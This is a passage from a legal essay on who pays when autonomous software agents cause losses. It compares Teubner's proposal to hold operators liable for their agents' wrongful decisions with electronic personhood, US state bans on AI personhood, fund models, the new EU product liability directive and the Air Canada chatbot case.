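Courts must also decide whether to judge the agent by a single decision or by its whole record. The firm's agent might lose less money on average than human advisers do and still make a mistake that no competent adviser would make. German law judges people by the particular act, so a surgeon's thousand successful operations do not excuse a careless one. If courts judge software in the same way, the client gets her €40,000. A better agent should also lead to fewer claims, which would limit the burden on the firm.

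### Incentives and accidental losses

Auer's most general objection is that these rules work through incentives that software does not feel. Human representatives are personally liable if they exceed their authority, which gives them a reason not to. Employees may worry that their employer will reclaim the damages from them. Auer therefore sees no point in applying the rules to software. She thinks the operator should simply program the agent not to exceed its authority.

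This works for limits that a programmer can state exactly. The firm programmed such limits and the agent obeyed them, but the client still lost €40,000. No list of prohibitions fully covers a duty to invest cautiously, which is partly why the firm uses an agent that weighs alternatives.

The point about incentives also does not fully support Auer's conclusion. German labour courts largely protect employees from paying for slight negligence, yet the employer remains fully liable to the customer under § 278. So the rule does not depend on the employee's fear of paying. It also makes sense as a way of placing the risks of delegation on the business that benefits from it.

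Operators respond to incentives. Suppose one client in a hundred suffers a wrongful loss of €40,000 each year, an average of €400 per client. A second review of every portfolio would cost €100 per client and prevent half of these losses. If the firm is liable only for its own carelessness, and courts do not require the second review, it has no financial reason to pay for one. Under Teubner's rule, the firm would spend €100 per client on the review and save €200 in liability.

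Auer also denies that an uncompensated loss is a defect in the law. The general principle is that whoever suffers an accidental loss bears it, and compensation is the exception. She thinks most losses are accidental in the legal sense and remain uncompensated without anyone finding this scandalous. She is right, and the client's loss alone does not show that the firm should pay.

Teubner therefore has to rely on the argument that software agents should be treated like human helpers. Auer rejects this comparison because software cannot respond to the threat of having to pay damages, but § 278 does not depend on that threat, so the comparison holds in contract. If an employee had carelessly bought the bonds, nobody would call the loss an accident. Auer's position is stronger in tort, where § 831 leaves some victims of careless employees without a claim against the employer.

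Teubner wants liability rules to compensate victims as well as give operators incentives. Beckers and Teubner complain that economic analysis focuses on care and levels of activity but gives fairly little weight to whether victims receive compensation. But a rule that makes operators pay for their agents' wrongful decisions achieves both aims, since the client gets her €40,000 and the firm has a reason to pay for the second review. Because the rule acts on the operator, it would work equally well if the agent had no legal status.

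## Full personhood, shared liability and liability without personhood

### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" that would owe compensation for any damage they caused. According to the philosophers Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* (2020), manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund for this compensation. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality.

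An electronic person can pay only what others have set aside for it, whereas Teubner's operator is liable with everything it owns. Suppose the law had required the agent that bought the property developers' bonds to hold €30,000. The client who lost €40,000 would be €10,000 short. If the same mistake had also cost a second client €40,000, the two would split the €30,000 and each would be €25,000 short. The investment firm would lose only its contribution, so it would have less reason to check the portfolios.

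Beckers and Teubner mention the need for assets only in passing. They mainly object that the electronic person does not fit what software does. Full personhood would make sense for programs that act in their own interest, which they think may exist in the future, but today's programs are assistants. Full personhood would not help with connected programs either, because a victim could not tell which of many electronic persons to sue.

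Schirmer has a different worry, which he calls the "humanization trap". In his view, legal personality in Western law is above all a matter of morality, so a robot that received it would have the same legal standing as a human and be presumed to have rights such as worker protection. His halfway status reverses that presumption, and he thinks it could help with making contracts and even in criminal law.

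The trap may be less dangerous than Teubner fears. A German limited company is a full legal person, and nobody has had to justify denying it workers' rights such as paid holiday. But Article 19 of the German constitution extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right allows, and companies use this to defend their property. Firms that ran electronic persons would have good reason to test how far such rights go.

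Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject the electronic person because they think machines cannot be responsible for anything. In their view, people are responsible for what they have reasons for, so responsibility requires the ability to weigh reasons and act on the better ones. It also requires strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals. Their example is a nurse who becomes frustrated with the health system and retrains as a gardener. A care robot might nurse very well, and someone could reprogram it for gardening, but it would not decide to change careers. It has only weak autonomy, the ability to choose the means to a goal someone else has set. They do not rule out that machines could one day have strong autonomy, but in 2020 they did not expect it in the foreseeable future.

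They add that unpredictability does not make something autonomous. Nobody can predict when Vesuvius will next erupt, but it is not autonomous, and couples who have lived together for years are autonomous even though they can often predict each other's reactions accurately. Teubner can accept this because he also requires a choice between alternatives, which a volcano does not make. His concept of autonomy is roughly their weak kind combined with unpredictability, which is enough for his purpose because the operator is responsible.

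In their last footnote, they raise an objection that is harder for Teubner to answer. They concede that someone might want an electronic person for purely practical reasons, but ask what purpose it would serve, since a fund could compensate victims without one. The same question applies to partial legal subjectivity if making operators liable would compensate the same victims.

### Laws against AI personhood

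Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which have become law. Idaho's was the first, and it provides that AI, like animals and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood", as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. The word "person" in Tennessee's statutes now excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines.

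Other bills have stalled or are just starting. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026. It seems to have failed after that, since in June the state had almost no AI regulation and one of the bill's sponsors hoped to bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's bill was still pending in June. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reported that a Kentucky legislator put forward a bill in September to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

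Ohio's sponsor defended the state's bill against AI personhood by appealing to the belief that humans bear God's image, and some states' bills ban personhood for AI, rivers and the weather in the same sentence. Legislators also worry that companies will blame their software. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it".

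Teubner has the same concern. Under his proposal, an operator who blamed the agent would be admitting liability, because the operator is liable for the agent's wrongful decisions. The bans might still block the proposal. Idaho's has no exception for a status limited to certain purposes, and a Tennessee court could hardly interpret a statute about persons to include an algorithm. A legislature could, however, keep such a ban and still make operators liable for their software as they are for their employees, because that rule requires only the operator to be a person.

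### Two proposals from 2025

*Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against an AI itself, in addition to suing the company that made it.

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can grant separately. Teubner would agree with that, but one use they suggest is to let people who make contracts with an AI sanction the AI itself, whereas Teubner's agent never pays or suffers a sanction. Their version would help if someone gave an agent some money, set it running and disappeared, leaving no operator to sue. But victims could collect only what the agent held, which is also the main weakness of the electronic person.

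Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should build agents for high-stakes uses to refuse illegal actions even when their operators demand them. An investment agent built this way would refuse an order to hide losses from clients. This proposal aims to prevent harm, while Teubner's rules apply after a wrongful decision has done damage. It would have done little for the client with the bonds, because nobody gave the agent an unlawful order.

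### When people and software act together

Partial status for a single agent is useful only if a court can identify the agent that went wrong. A court cannot do this in Beckers and Teubner's case of the journalists who accused an innocent company, because the software worked as programmed and the journalists checked its results diligently.

Beckers and Teubner propose network liability, in which the court attributes the accusation to the association of reporters and software as a whole, so it does not have to separate their contributions. The people and firms behind the association pay, but one central member pays first to spare the victim a search. This is usually the software's producer, though in journalism it may be the news organization. That member recovers money from the others according to how much each controls and profits from the network. If the accused company lost €300,000 and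 the producer's share was 60 per cent, the producer would pay the €300,000 and recover €120,000 from the others.

The idea of shares comes from American market-share liability, which García-Micó traces to the 1980s and the victims of diethylstilbestrol, a drug sold by many manufacturers. A victim who could not prove whose pills had caused the harm could claim from manufacturers in proportion to their sales.

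The comparison is imperfect because every diethylstilbestrol manufacturer had sold a harmful drug and only the link to a particular victim was missing, whereas everyone in the journalism case did their job properly. A newsroom that used no software and checked its story just as carefully would normally owe no damages under fault liability, so equal treatment counts against Beckers and Teubner here. They need another reason to make the network pay, and argue that its members built the association and profit from it. This reason is respectable, but it would apply to human newsrooms too.

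### Funds for connected programs

For the flash crash, Beckers and Teubner give up looking for a responsible actor and propose a fund. Users and producers of trading algorithms would pay a small market access fee based on their market share, and the financial authorities would supervise the fund. The authorities could also order a "digital clean-up", for instance by making firms slow their algorithms down. Beckers and Teubner model the fund on the American Superfund for environmental damage, which pays for clean-up as well as compensation.

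Under Beckers and Teubner's proposal, the fund would compensate investors for a crash only if the connected algorithms had broken a law or a trading rule, because investors accept ordinary volatility as a risk. This limit is sensible but hard to reconcile with their description of the problem, in which each algorithm acts correctly and the damage comes from the way the algorithms reinforce one another. In the 2010 crash, the alleged breach was one trader's false orders. If every program had followed the rules and the market had crashed anyway, the fund would apparently pay nothing.

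A national fund also faces a practical difficulty, because connected programs operate across borders. García-Micó reports that the English book presents a worldwide agreement as the better solution but proposes a European fund as a fallback, which other countries would ideally copy.

### How the groups lost their personhood

Teubner has changed his mind about how much legal status these groups need:

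| Version | People and software together | Connected programs |
|---|---|---|
| Teubner, 2018 summary | The association makes contracts itself and has limited personhood | The risk pool has limited personhood |
| Teubner, 2019 | The association could hold rights and duties, an option nobody has tried | Liability attaches to decisions, not to persons |
| English book, as García-Micó describes it | The network has limited capacity | Personhood is irrelevant and a fund pays |
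| Beckers and Teubner, 2023 | The software is a node in a network whose members pay | A fund pays |
| Beckers and Teubner, 2024 | Network liability under present law, with full legal subjects as a later reform | A fund pays |

In the 2018 summary, Teubner wrote that the law should stop looking for actors and focus on risky decisions, yet he concluded that even risk pools needed limited personhood. He dropped that conclusion in the 2019 text. There, everyone whose decisions fall within a pool becomes a compulsory member, and the state makes them liable.

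For associations, the 2024 book first proposes network liability, which requires no new legal person. Its proposed later reform would make the association a full legal subject, which goes beyond the limited personhood proposed in 2018. By "under present law", Beckers and Teubner presumably mean that courts could develop the liability of a human-machine association from existing doctrines, since they wrote in 2023 that current law does not provide for it.

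Beckers and Teubner themselves propose compensating victims of connected programs without making any software a legal subject. The claim that legal status is necessary now applies only to the single agent.

### Strict liability

Teubner says most authors regard strict liability as the best way to deal with autonomous software outside contract. He thinks they misunderstand the risk, because strict liability covers dangerous but lawful activities, whereas the issue with a software agent is whether its decision was unlawful. He also considers strict liability's usual exclusion of purely financial loss unacceptable for software agents.

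Auer denies that the two risks differ in kind. She agrees that software needs no special strict liability for now, but only because nobody yet knows how digital systems will cause damage. She thinks this is a bad time to introduce either new liability rules or new kinds of legal person.

Auer's argument is stronger for physical injuries. If a self-driving car breaks a pedestrian's leg, the car's keeper pays under the existing strict liability for cars, and nobody has to decide whether braking late was a mistake. The victim is compensated even if the car's decision was reasonable, which Teubner's rule would not guarantee.

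Financial losses are different because losing money is a normal result of investing. A firm strictly liable for every loss its agent caused would be insuring its clients against falling markets. Beckers and Teubner argue that strict liability for the trading computer K1 would cover lawful trades as well as unlawful ones. They are right that liability for financial loss needs a test of wrongfulness, but a rule making operators liable could include one.

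Beckers and Teubner also think strict liability is unfair to operators, who would pay for risks that programmers and producers had created. The same objection may seem to apply to their own rule, which makes the operator exclusively liable for the agent's wrong decisions. They answer that the operator took on that particular risk by choosing to delegate the task, while the manufacturer remains liable for defects.

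### The new EU rules

Manufacturers' liability will soon expand in the EU. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which treats software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. Victims must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

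Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. In Matthias's example, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop and runs into a child. If a manufacturer sold such a robot under the new rules, the child would have a good chance of compensation even though no human had been careless. For injuries like this, the responsibility gap is much smaller than when Matthias described it in 2004.

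The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the client recovers none of the €40,000. The engineering company that the newsletter wrongly called insolvent also has no claim under the directive, both because it lost only profit and because the directive compensates only human beings.

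The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a person's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. The withdrawal made little difference to the client, because she would still have needed to show that someone was at fault, and everyone at her investment firm had been careful.

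### The airline's chatbot

A court can also treat a program's mistake as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

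The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It awarded C$650.88 in damages.

The passenger's loss was purely financial, and he recovered it although the chatbot had no legal status. But the tribunal based the award on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A court that applied the same standard to the Frankfurt investment firm might find it careless after all and award the client her €40,000. If the court accepted that weekly checks of a well-tested product were enough, she would get nothing unless the law treated the software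 like a human helper under § 278.
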